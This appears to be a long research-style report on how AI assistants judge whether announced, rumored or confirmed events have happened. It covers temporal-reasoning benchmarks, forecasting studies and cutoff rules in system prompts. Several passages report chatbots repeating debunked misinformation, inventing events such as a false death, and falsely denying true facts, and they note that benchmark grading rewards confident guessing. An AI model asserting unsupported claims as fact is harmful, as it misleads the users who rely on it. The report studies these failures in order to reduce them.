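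Suppose a leak about a successor to the Nova 4 would double the odds of a March launch, and ten websites repeat it. An assistant that treated the ten pages as independent would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, instead of 2. To avoid this, it has to trace the date on each page to its source. A single notice from the manufacturer should then outweigh all ten pages. In the same experiments, additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent, but it also changed some of the models' other preferences between sources.

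When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, some repeated the misinformation even though Full Fact had already published corrections. An AI answer can also report an event that never happened, as Tom's Guide described in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*.

True and false material about the same event can appear side by side. The American government had confirmed Maduro's capture, but the EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* showed that some widely shared pictures of it were fake. An assistant that found only the fact-check might conclude that the capture was also fake. An assistant that trusted the fake pictures would be right that the capture happened, but its evidence would be false.

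### What a search cannot find

A web search cannot find the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a pending court ruling. A page that appears to report such an outcome contains a forecast, a rumor or a fabrication.

Searching for such an answer can even make the assistant less careful. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved answers to answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining when the answer was unknown or the premise false. The EBU study cites a similar trend reported by the rating company NewsGuard. Chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted live search. NewsGuard considered this one reason the chatbots repeated more false claims about the news.

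In the over-searching experiments, models also abstained much more often when the search results contained negative evidence. For a phone without a release date, that evidence could be a recent statement from the manufacturer that it has not set one.

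## What do temporal-reasoning benchmarks measure?

An assistant that finds an April announcement of an October launch still has to compare both dates with today's. Researchers measure skills like this with temporal-reasoning benchmarks, which are sets of questions about dates, durations and the order of events. The best-known benchmarks test quite different skills, so a high score on one is weak evidence that an assistant would do well on the others.

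### Date arithmetic and event ordering

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) includes 1,850 arithmetic questions. For example, if a driver's license expires on 18 May 2017 and the holder can renew it 117 days in advance, what is the earliest renewal date? The answer is 21 January. The researchers gathered a few such questions, asked 15 annotators for more, and turned them into small programs that fill in new values and compute the answer.

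Another 2,800 questions test the order of events. For most of them, a program generates a network of 5 to 30 entities with names like E59, links them by relations like R20, and gives each link a start and end time. The rest, one in seven, use real facts, but the researchers replaced the names with similar codes. One question is "Immediately before E59, which entity was the R20 of E6?" The prompt lists all the facts, and the model's answer must match the one the program computed.

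The meaningless names keep a model from relying on what it already knows. When Fatemi and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Advanced the dates of Chelsea's football coaches, it correctly answered that Frank Lampard came before Mauricio Pochettino. When they replaced the names with E1 to E5 and kept the same dates, it picked the wrong coach.

The scores from 2024 are now out of date. GPT-4 got 76 percent of the addition and subtraction questions right, but only 16 percent of those about the time between two dates. A faster version of GPT-4 got 55 percent of the before-and-after questions right and put whole lists in order 28 percent of the time.

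*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) argues that the single arithmetic score in Test of Time can't show which step failed, because it combines understanding the story, reading the date, calculating and formatting the answer. One of *PRIMETIME*'s own tasks is just to add 250 days to a date in a standard format. In an updated version of the paper that includes newer models, GPT-5 scored 88 to 97 percent on this task, depending on the wording of the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 percent with a plain request but 24 percent with one of the prompts that included worked examples. Each score is based on only 100 questions.

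A more realistic task combines several steps. For example, a user needs 250 days to prepare for an event on 27 August 2028 and asks whether starting on 2 January that year leaves enough time. It doesn't, because 250 days after 2 January is 8 September. The table shows the range of scores across different prompts. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Model | No request to reason step by step | With such a request |
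|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 99–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54–68% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| GPT-5 | 60–71% | 75–86% |

Claude Opus 4.5 could do the calculation but often didn't do it before answering. That fits the likely explanation for why some assistants began their answers with "No" when asked in January 2026 whether 2027 was next year. All the models in the table now have successors, which may not have this weakness. The arithmetic is easy to teach. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters added 250 days correctly every time.

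However, such training may not help with other questions about time. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on arithmetic or ordering questions from one benchmark at a time. Scores on that type of question rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the same benchmark, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on a different one.

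Abbood and colleagues also had a language model rate what each question requires, and concluded that current benchmarks largely reward "remembering how time typically works". That kind of knowledge can mislead a model on questions about future events, since it may invent a date from the usual launch month.

### Knowing when a fact held

A model may know that the basketball player Jimmy Butler played for the Chicago Bulls without knowing when. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet et al., 2025) tests for this with the TimeStress dataset. One item reads "On June 17, 1989, which basketball team did Jimmy Butler belong to? Chicago Bulls". Butler played there from 2011 to 2017 and was not yet born in June 1989.

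The model doesn't have to write an answer. The researchers measure how probable it finds "Chicago Bulls" after the question with a wrong date and after the same question with a correct one, such as a day in 2014. The model wins the comparison if

p(answer | question with correct date) > p(answer | question with wrong date).

The 2,003 facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and GPT-4o turned them into questions. The researchers kept only well-known facts that had start and end dates, lasted more than three years and ended before 2021.

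The test covered 18 open models, mostly from 2024. The five best preferred the correctly dated statement 72 to 83 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. But the most reliable model preferred it in every comparison for only 6 percent of the facts. This standard is harsh because each fact goes through hundreds of comparisons or more, and a single error counts as failure.

The kind of error is more worrying than the 6 percent. Even for facts for which a model chose correctly in at least 95 percent of comparisons, 9 percent of the wrong dates it preferred were at least three times the fact's duration from its midpoint. For Butler's time in Chicago, that would mean a date in the mid-1990s or earlier. A model that got every year right for a fact often failed when the question added a month or a day.

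This skill matters for announcements because an assistant has to recognize that "scheduled for October" was true in May and may not be true in December. But TimeStress leaves out facts that still hold, which are the ones that can change during the gap period. A model could also get every comparison right and still write "will be released" about a phone that is already on sale. The method requires access to a model's probabilities, so it is hard to repeat on the leading commercial models.

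### Questions whose answers change

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions written by researchers and paid freelancers. One question is "What is Brad Pitt's most recent movie as an actor?", and the answer at the time was *Babylon*. A quarter of the questions have answers that never change, a quarter have answers that change over several years, a quarter have answers that change within a year, and a quarter have false premises. The researchers excluded questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and set a date for reviewing each remaining answer.

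Each response received two grades. Relaxed grading considers only whether the main answer is correct, while strict grading also requires every other statement to be true and up to date. In April 2023, without web search, the best scores were 46.4 percent under relaxed grading and 32.0 percent under strict grading. GPT-4 answered at most 15 percent of the fast-changing questions correctly and declined to answer 60 percent.

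Newer models do much better. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, correctly answered 74.3 percent of FreshQA overall and 46.8 percent of its fast-changing questions. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that search raised the average score of five somewhat older models from 56.4 to 72.6 percent.

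The most recent results are in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). On FreshQA questions about rapidly changing facts, GPT-5.4 scored 69.4 percent without search and 85.7 percent with it. The published percentages imply that this subset has only 49 questions, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

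Results on live information depend heavily on the questions. Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems scored about 60 percent on an earlier benchmark of current news questions in 2022, while the best chatbots scored about 95 percent on Suzgun and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions in 2026. But in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), the best models averaged only 46 percent over six days in January. They often found a date in one step of a search and then failed to return to the current date in the next. A system prompt telling the models to prioritize the current date raised accuracy on such questions, but only to 40.4 percent.

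FreshQA's questions are the closest of the three benchmarks' to those people ask about coming events, but its grading suits such questions poorly. Vu and colleagues give credit only for an answer that is confident and definitive or that makes the correct answer obvious. Strict grading accepts a warning about possibly outdated information only if the fact clearly hasn't changed.

For example, an assistant with a May cutoff and no search can say on 6 December only that the Nova 4, the invented phone from the earlier examples, was due in October and that it doesn't know whether the phone came out. If the phone did come out in October, this answer would probably get no credit, while the unsupported "It came out in October" would get full credit. The grading therefore rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do.

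A model with outdated knowledge can also earn credit by luck. Vu and colleagues give the example of the Emmy for best drama series. *Succession* was the most recent winner when they wrote, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly without knowing about the later win.

### How benchmarks go out of date

A correct answer key becomes wrong when the facts change. SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the questions with changeable answers in five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24 and 64 percent of these answers no longer matched current facts. GPT-4o mini was affected most on one benchmark, where it was marked wrong for giving the current answer to 24 percent of these questions.

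Some of the apparent changes may be mistakes, because Jiang and colleagues looked up the current facts automatically, and their manual check found this process about 90 percent accurate. Even regularly updated benchmarks can have outdated answer keys. Hu and colleagues examined errors in the answer keys of FreshQA and two similar benchmarks and found that 86 percent came from outdated information. In most of these cases the answer had changed, and in the rest the cited page no longer supported the answer.

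The other problem is contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers enter the training data of later models. A model may then recall an answer it was supposed to find or work out. Zhang and colleagues address this by writing new questions about recent news every few months. Gemini 3 Pro got 74.3 percent on FreshQA without internet access but only 20.5 percent on their questions.

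They attribute the difference to memorization, but the model could have known the answers without having seen FreshQA. A quarter of its questions were written to have answers that never change, and a model with newer training data will know many of the others from ordinary news. The new questions are also harder because they require combining several articles. Models can still guess some of them. When asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several correctly inferred that it was the CIA.

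Zhang and colleagues exclude questions whose answers may change, which keeps their answer key correct. This rule also removes most questions about announced dates, because a company can move a launch at any time. Zhang and colleagues plan a separate extension for questions with changing answers.

### Invented timelines

Invented facts avoid both problems. Nothing in the real world can change who was the R20 of E6, and a program can produce new questions whenever a model may have seen the old ones. The old questions do need to be replaced, because Fatemi and colleagues published theirs online, and a later model can memorize them just as it can memorize real facts.

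Test of Time gives up realism by listing only true facts and including everything the model needs. The facts have no sources or publication dates, and no later statement corrects an earlier one. For an assistant answering a question about the Nova 4, most of the difficulty is in deciding which statements to believe.

Using real material brings back some of this difficulty. *TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 38,522 questions based on Wikidata, news and long conversations, but a model's training data may cover the same events. *SocietyBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, replaces the names in real events, shifts the dates and withholds everything after a set day. This keeps the messiness of real events while making them harder to recognize. Fatemi and colleagues warn that, even after renaming, the remaining facts may let a model identify the original, or the new name may create a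 false statement about a real person.

### What the scores leave out

An assistant that does date arithmetic perfectly can work out that October 2026 has passed by 6 December. It can still call a rumor confirmed, because arithmetic doesn't show whether the October date came from the manufacturer or from an anonymous leak. Knowing when past facts held doesn't prevent this mistake either. FreshQA's correct answers cover what is true, but not how firmly a plan is established.

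No benchmark appears to score whether an answer marks an event as scheduled, rumored or unknown. The closest is a controlled test by Hu and colleagues that gives a model a fixed set of pages, some of them misleading. For a question about the record for Album of the Year wins, one page gives an outdated tie, another covers only performing artists, and an unreliable page from 2026 names a fabricated new record holder. The researchers added newer misleading pages because nearly all the misleading pages in two similar benchmarks were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always relying on the newest page.

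An invented claim on an unreliable page resembles a product rumor, but the test has a true answer for the model to find, so rejecting the claim is enough. When a launch date leaks, there may be no official date to give instead, so the best answer reports the leak and says that nobody has confirmed it.

### A possible benchmark for event status

A test of event status would need dated questions, a dated record of evidence and a correct status for each date. Suppose a leak in March 2026 gives October as the launch month for the Nova 4. The manufacturer confirms this in April, postpones the launch in September without giving a new date, and releases the phone in November. Counting the period before the leak, the question "When is the Nova 4 coming out?" has five different correct statuses.

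| Date of the question | Latest evidence | Correct status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | None | Without any source |
| 20 March 2026 | Leak naming October | Rumored |
| 1 May 2026 | Manufacturer's announcement for October | Officially scheduled |
| 15 September 2026 | Postponement without a new date | Announced without a date |
| 6 December 2026 | Reviews of the phone on sale | Completed |

This answer key would not go out of date, because the status on 1 May remains "officially scheduled" whatever happens later. Contamination would still be a problem, because the training data of a model trained in 2027 might include the November release, which could influence its answer for May. The test would therefore need new events regularly, or renamed ones with shifted dates.

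The table applies when the assistant can see all the evidence up to the date of the question. A test of the gap period should use a record that stops earlier. If the record stops at the end of May, it is no longer enough to determine the status on 6 December. The answer key therefore has to account for both the question date and the date of the last available evidence.

The record should also contain traps, such as a new leak that contradicts an older official notice. Otherwise, a model could score well by repeating the newest page.

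Finally, the scoring has to discourage needless hedging. Suppose that naming the correct status earns 1 point, naming a wrong one costs *c* points, and replying "I can't confirm that" costs *h* points when the record settles the matter. A model that is right with probability *p* should then name a status if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > −*h*, or *p* > (*c* − *h*)/(1 + *c*).

With no penalty for hedging, this is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, and *c* = 3 gives a confidence threshold of 75 percent. A model that always names a status and is right 70 percent of the time would average −0.2 points, while one that always hedges would score zero. With a hedging penalty of *h* = 1, the threshold drops to 50 percent and a model that always hedges averages −1. The hedging penalty must stay below *c*, because at *h* = *c* any guess with a chance of being right would score better on average than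 hedging. When the record doesn't show the current status, as in the example that stops in May, an answer that says so and gives the last known plan should earn the full point.

The hardest part may be agreeing on an event's correct status. An executive who mentions "this autumn" in an interview has arguably announced a release without a date, or perhaps only expressed a hope. Two of the FreshQA researchers agreed on at least 96 percent of the answers they both graded, but they were comparing answers with known facts. Agreement on event status would probably be lower, and a benchmark should report the agreement rate alongside its scores.

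## How reliable are announced dates, and should an assistant make a forecast?

On 1 May 2026, the correct status of the Nova 4, the invented phone from the earlier examples, was "officially scheduled" for October. That status describes the manufacturer's plan. Someone deciding whether to wait for the phone or buy another one also wants to know how likely it is to come out in October, and can't learn that from the announcement.

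"The company has announced October" reports a plan that anyone can check against the announcement, while "It will probably be late" is a forecast that has to be based on how similar plans have worked out and any news about this one.

### How often schedules slip

Crowdfunded products usually arrive, but later than announced. On sites such as Kickstarter, people pay for a product before it exists, and its creator gives an expected delivery date. Mollick (2013) found in *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* that over 75 percent of projects delivered late. *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, Mollick's survey of 47,188 backers, estimates that about 9 percent of funded projects never deliver, with a possible range of 5 to 14 percent.

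Large projects also tend to miss their targets. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent of more than 16,000 projects, from railways to IT systems, met both their budget and their schedule. This figure overstates the problem with dates, since a project that opened on time but went over budget also counts as a miss. Delays can also come shortly before the planned date. The operator of Berlin's new airport canceled its 3 June 2012 opening less than four weeks beforehand, and the airport opened in October 2020.

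One common cause of delays is the planning fallacy, a term the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. People estimate how long a task will take by imagining its steps, and they leave out most of what could go wrong, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students estimated 34 days on average but took more than 55. Even their estimates assuming everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days.

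The usual remedy is to start with the base rate, the share of similar plans that succeeded, and consider the details afterward. An assistant's model was trained on reports of thousands of launches and has no stake in them. But its estimate of how often dates hold may be too favorable, because announcements get much more coverage than quiet delays.

Some scheduled dates are deadlines for a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a target date for its decision on each new drug application. It aims to meet this date for 90 percent of standard applications, and it usually achieves that goal. But the decision may be a rejection. "The FDA is due to decide by 12 March" is therefore a fairly reliable statement, but the schedule doesn't support saying "the drug will be approved on 12 March."

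A scheduled date is more reliable for a law than for a phone, because a law with a fixed start date takes effect unless someone stops it, while a phone comes out only if its maker finishes it. But legislatures do postpone laws. The European Union's deforestation regulation was due to apply from December 2024, but lawmakers postponed it by a year in 2024 and by another year in 2025. The American REAL ID Act of 2005 set a 2008 deadline for stricter identity cards, and airports began to enforce it in May 2025. Both laws required companies or state governments to prepare extensively. Laws like these are probably more likely to be delayed than a small change to a tax rate, so a base rate for all laws would be a poor estimate for either kind.

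Dates also become more reliable as they get closer. In 2010, the studio planned to release the Avatar sequel in December 2014. It moved the date many times, then announced in July 2020 that the film would come out on 16 December 2022, and it did. A model with an early training cutoff may know only one of the earlier, less reliable dates.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score:

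Brier score = (*f* − *o*)².

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, which is the usual reference point (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*).

Suppose an assistant gives a 70 percent chance that the Nova 4 will launch in October. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70 percent, the average score over many such forecasts is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The table compares this forecast with other answers to the same question.

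| Stated probability | Score if it launches | Score if it doesn't | Average if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

An assistant that flatly states "It will launch in October" does worse on average than one that always answers 50 percent. In general, if the true chance is *p*, then

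average score = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last part doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true chance. This removes the incentive to bluff that ordinary benchmarks create. It also lets a model that is 70 percent sure give a useful forecast, even when the threshold rule for guessing requires more confidence for a flat answer.

Under the same formula, scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If 95 percent of a group of laws start on time, always answering 95 percent scores 0.0475 without any knowledge of a particular law. For events that happen half the time, always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50 percent chance and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives only the base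 rate for the others scores about 0.125. One who gives only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10, which looks better. A forecaster's score is therefore most informative when compared with the score for always giving the base rate on the same questions.

### How well do language models forecast?

The best AI systems now forecast almost as well as experts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for bots, automated systems built on one or more language models. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the platform hid their forecasts from the bots.

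Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared them with the combined forecasts of the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

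Forecast quality depends heavily on the system. In the summer tournament, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, many of which give a model a news summary and a standard prompt. These had reached the top ten in earlier tournaments, but in spring 2026 none did, and only one made the top 20. The winning bot ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts.

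ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

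Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison is with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence on this point because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

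*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that ForecastBench entrants receive the current market price, which is itself a forecast by many people. Of the entrants with enough resolved market questions by 11 August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. This weakens the case that the systems have independent insight. That may not matter to a user if the assistant can look up a good market price and pass it on, but few people bet on the launch date of an ordinary gadget, so there may be no good price to look up.

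Chat assistants are usually much simpler systems than the leading forecasting bots, and without search they forecast far less well. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Always stating the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only a little better. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, so a general upgrade doesn't guarantee better forecasts. All the models tested now have successors, and search would probably help.

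### Revising a forecast after news

A forecast also has to change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Take the 70 percent chance of an October launch again, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Suppose a newspaper reports a supplier problem in September, and such a report is three times as likely if the phone will be late as if it will be on time. The odds should fall to a third of their previous value, 0.78 to 1, which is a probability of 44 percent. A model that reacts too weakly might stop at 57 percent, and one that reacts twice as strongly as it should, dividing the odds by nine instead of three, would drop to 21 percent.

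Studies have found both errors. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items. They asked small models for a probability before and after each item and compared the change with that of the human crowd. The models' probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed the same when the crowd's did, in only 22 to 35 percent of cases. Picking "up", "down" or "no change" at random would match a third of the time. The changes were also generally too small.

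Part of this gap may come from the measurement, since the models answered on a ten-point scale and a crowd forecast can move by a single percentage point. When asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 44 percent when the model was given the whole series of news items instead of just the latest. This is a bad sign for forecasting release dates, where a later notice often replaces an earlier one.

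Larger models can have the opposite problem and react too strongly to new evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and asked after each how likely a biological hypothesis was. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both changed their estimates by more than the outcomes justified. The two studies cover different subjects, and Igoe and colleagues compared the models with actual outcomes, while Yuan and colleagues compared them with human forecasts. Together they don't support a simple correction such as telling every model to react more strongly.

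Some specialized systems improve as they gather evidence. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that one trained forecaster's average Brier score on ForecastBench questions improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded estimates, with little change in the final quarter of its research. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it searches. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, it was the only method in the comparison that significantly beat a baseline built from crowd forecasts and historical rates.

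### Why forecasting tests can mislead

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often use a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they were still to come. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answer can leak into such a test.

A backtest uses only questions whose answers are already known, so the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose researchers in 2025 use a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if she has died. Similarly, if a backtest run in 2027 asks whether the Nova 4 will come out before 2030, the answer is probably "yes", because a "no" would not be certain until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and at least 10 percent in another.

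Stated cutoffs can also mislead researchers, because later training stages and the system prompt may contain newer facts. For example, Claude's system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration when the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release, since its weights normally don't change after that.

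Some of the outcomes in Li and colleagues' test may have been in the models' training data. The test treats questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward as later than every model's cutoff, but it lists cutoffs after that date for three of the four Claude models, including January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models scored slightly worse on questions from before 2025, whose outcomes they were more likely to have learned, so memory probably didn't help much.

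Search can also leak later information, because search engines don't reliably respect date limits. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo with a cutoff of September 2024 and got a page about its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even correctly dated results can hint at later events when today's search engine ranks old pages by their current importance. A search for Wuhan limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

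Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*. They checked 200 research runs in which a model searched freely for evidence about past events. In 181 of them, the search returned pages dated on or after the cutoff, which was three days before the event's end date. With a strict date filter, no such pages appeared, but in 23 of 200 runs, pages with earlier dates still contained later information.

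These flaws are a good reason to give more weight to live tests such as the Metaculus tournaments, where nobody knows the answers when the bots submit their forecasts. But live tests can't show how well a bot would do on subjects they don't cover, since forecasting platforms choose questions that interest their users. The flaws also don't prove that any particular system forecasts badly, and Paleka and colleagues don't claim that they do.

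### The case for and against adding a forecast

The case for a forecast is strongest when the announced date alone would mislead. Suppose someone wants to give a crowdfunded gadget as a birthday present in late March, and its creator promises delivery that month. An assistant that only repeats the promise leaves out the most useful thing it knows, that most such products arrive late.

The main argument against forecasting is that people may mistake a guess for news. If an assistant answers that the Nova 4 "will probably slip to November", a user may tell friends that the phone has been delayed. Another assistant might later find that claim on a forum and repeat it. Giving a probability can make this worse. Li and colleagues warn that users tend to trust precise-looking probabilities more than they should.

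A forecast can also influence the event it predicts. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the risks of AI forecasting. If assistants tell thousands of companies that a law will probably be postponed, some will stop preparing, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for postponing it.

These objections apply mainly to forecasts without a clear label or a stated basis, and an assistant can supply both. It should always give the plan first, with its source and date. A forecast is worth adding if similar schedules often slip and a delay would affect what the user does, so a film that opens next week doesn't need one. The forecast should be in a separate sentence that names the comparison group, preferably with a rough number, since readers disagree about what words such as "likely" mean.

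The assistant's advice doesn't have to assume the most likely outcome. Even if a law has a 60 percent chance of being postponed, a company that faces a large fine should prepare for the original date.

### A worked answer for the January law

Suppose the invented law from the earlier example is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The user asks on 6 December 2026 whether it will, and the assistant has a cutoff at the end of May and no web search.

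The assistant needs a base rate for laws in the same position. Suppose the same legislature has passed 40 comparable laws that still had their original start date seven months beforehand. Six of them then missed that date, four because of changes made more than 26 days before it and two because of changes made in the last 26 days. The base rate for delay is therefore 15 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percent, so "about one in seven" is precise enough.

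A good answer would then be:

> My information ends in May 2026, when the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's website should show any changes since then. About one in seven comparable laws that had reached this point missed their start dates, so I expect this one to start on time. An amendment or a court order could still delay it, even this month. Unless you find a delay, I'd prepare for 1 January.

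With web search, the assistant could check the official page. If the date hasn't changed by 6 December, the comparison should exclude the four earlier delays, which leaves 2 delays among 36 laws, or one in 18.

News about this particular law can matter more than either figure. In early December 2024, an American court blocked a law that required millions of companies to report their owners by 1 January 2025. Appeals judges lifted the block on 23 December, and other appeals judges restored it three days later. If the search finds a similar lawsuit against the January law, with a hearing on 20 December, the one-in-18 figure no longer applies, and the assistant should tell the user about the hearing.

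## How should an answer separate confirmed, planned and rumored events?

The suggested reply about the January law gave the plan and the date of the information, put the forecast in a separate sentence and pointed to the legislature's website. In their published instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI ask their assistants for parts of such an answer. Encyclopedia editors, journalists and intelligence analysts have dealt with the same problem for much longer, and some of their rules are more precise.

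### Anthropic's instructions since 2024

Anthropic's published system prompts go back to July 2024. The oldest, in *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), has one sentence on the subject, which tells the model that its knowledge ended in August 2023 and that it should answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would when talking to someone from the current date.

A useful comparison is someone who followed the phone business closely until the end of May 2026 and then spent six months at sea without news, because they would know that time had passed. If asked in December about the Nova 4, the invented phone due in October, they would say that it was due in October, not that it will come out in October, and they would probably ask whether it had arrived.

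But the same person might refuse to believe surprising news, or assume that every plan had worked out. Later prompts have rules for these cases. In the August 2025 prompt in *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4* (2025), Anthropic instructs the model not to agree with or deny claims about events after its cutoff, and to tell users that it can't know either way. When a user asks who holds an office, the model should give its latest information and add that things may have changed. It should also check for false presuppositions if it is uncertain.

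In its early 2026 prompts, Anthropic also tells the model to direct users to web search whenever newer events could have made its knowledge outdated. In the 9 November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states the cutoff rules more briefly, asking the model to keep caveats short and mention its cutoff only when relevant.

Anthropic doesn't update all its models' instructions at the same time. On 29 May 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 3 still had its 2024 wording, although the model's knowledge was almost three years old. Developers who build other products on Claude have to write their own rules.

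The rule against confirming or denying would have prevented ChatGPT's false denial in WIRED's test. It works for both true and false claims, which a model without search often can't tell apart. But taken literally, it is too cautious about events that were almost certain to happen. American law set the midterm elections for 3 November 2026, so a model with a May cutoff can safely say in December that they took place and that it doesn't know who won. A well-informed person would answer the same way, so the older comparison to such a person is the better guide here.

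Neither rule covers how strong the evidence was before the cutoff. An official notice from April and an anonymous leak from April are both "before May", so the model has to distinguish them without help from this part of the prompt.

### Notices about two particular events

Anthropic's prompts also contain notices about individual events. Willison (2025) suggests in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things a model did before its developer told it not to. This is a guess about the developer's motives, but it fits both notices.

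Anthropic's August 2025 system prompt told Claude Opus 4 that Donald Trump was the current president, having defeated Kamala Harris in November 2024 and taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president. Its training data covered Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election but, because of the cutoff, included little about his 2024 victory.

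Both the election and the inauguration came before the model's stated cutoff at the end of January 2025, so the gap period can't be the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 has reliable knowledge to the end of May 2025, and Anthropic still included the notice in its prompt in late 2026. A likely explanation is that the training text contained years of articles rejecting a claim that Trump had won, and only a few months of articles about an election he did win. Anthropic left the notice out for Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is eight months later than Opus 4.6's, presumably because its training text included enough about the new presidency.

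The second notice covers Anthropic's suspension of two models under the June 2026 export controls. Willison (2026) reads it as a way to keep Claude from answering questions about the suspension incorrectly. With only the general rule, Claude would have had to tell users that it could neither confirm nor deny the suspension. It might also have dismissed the story as invented, since the story is quite surprising.

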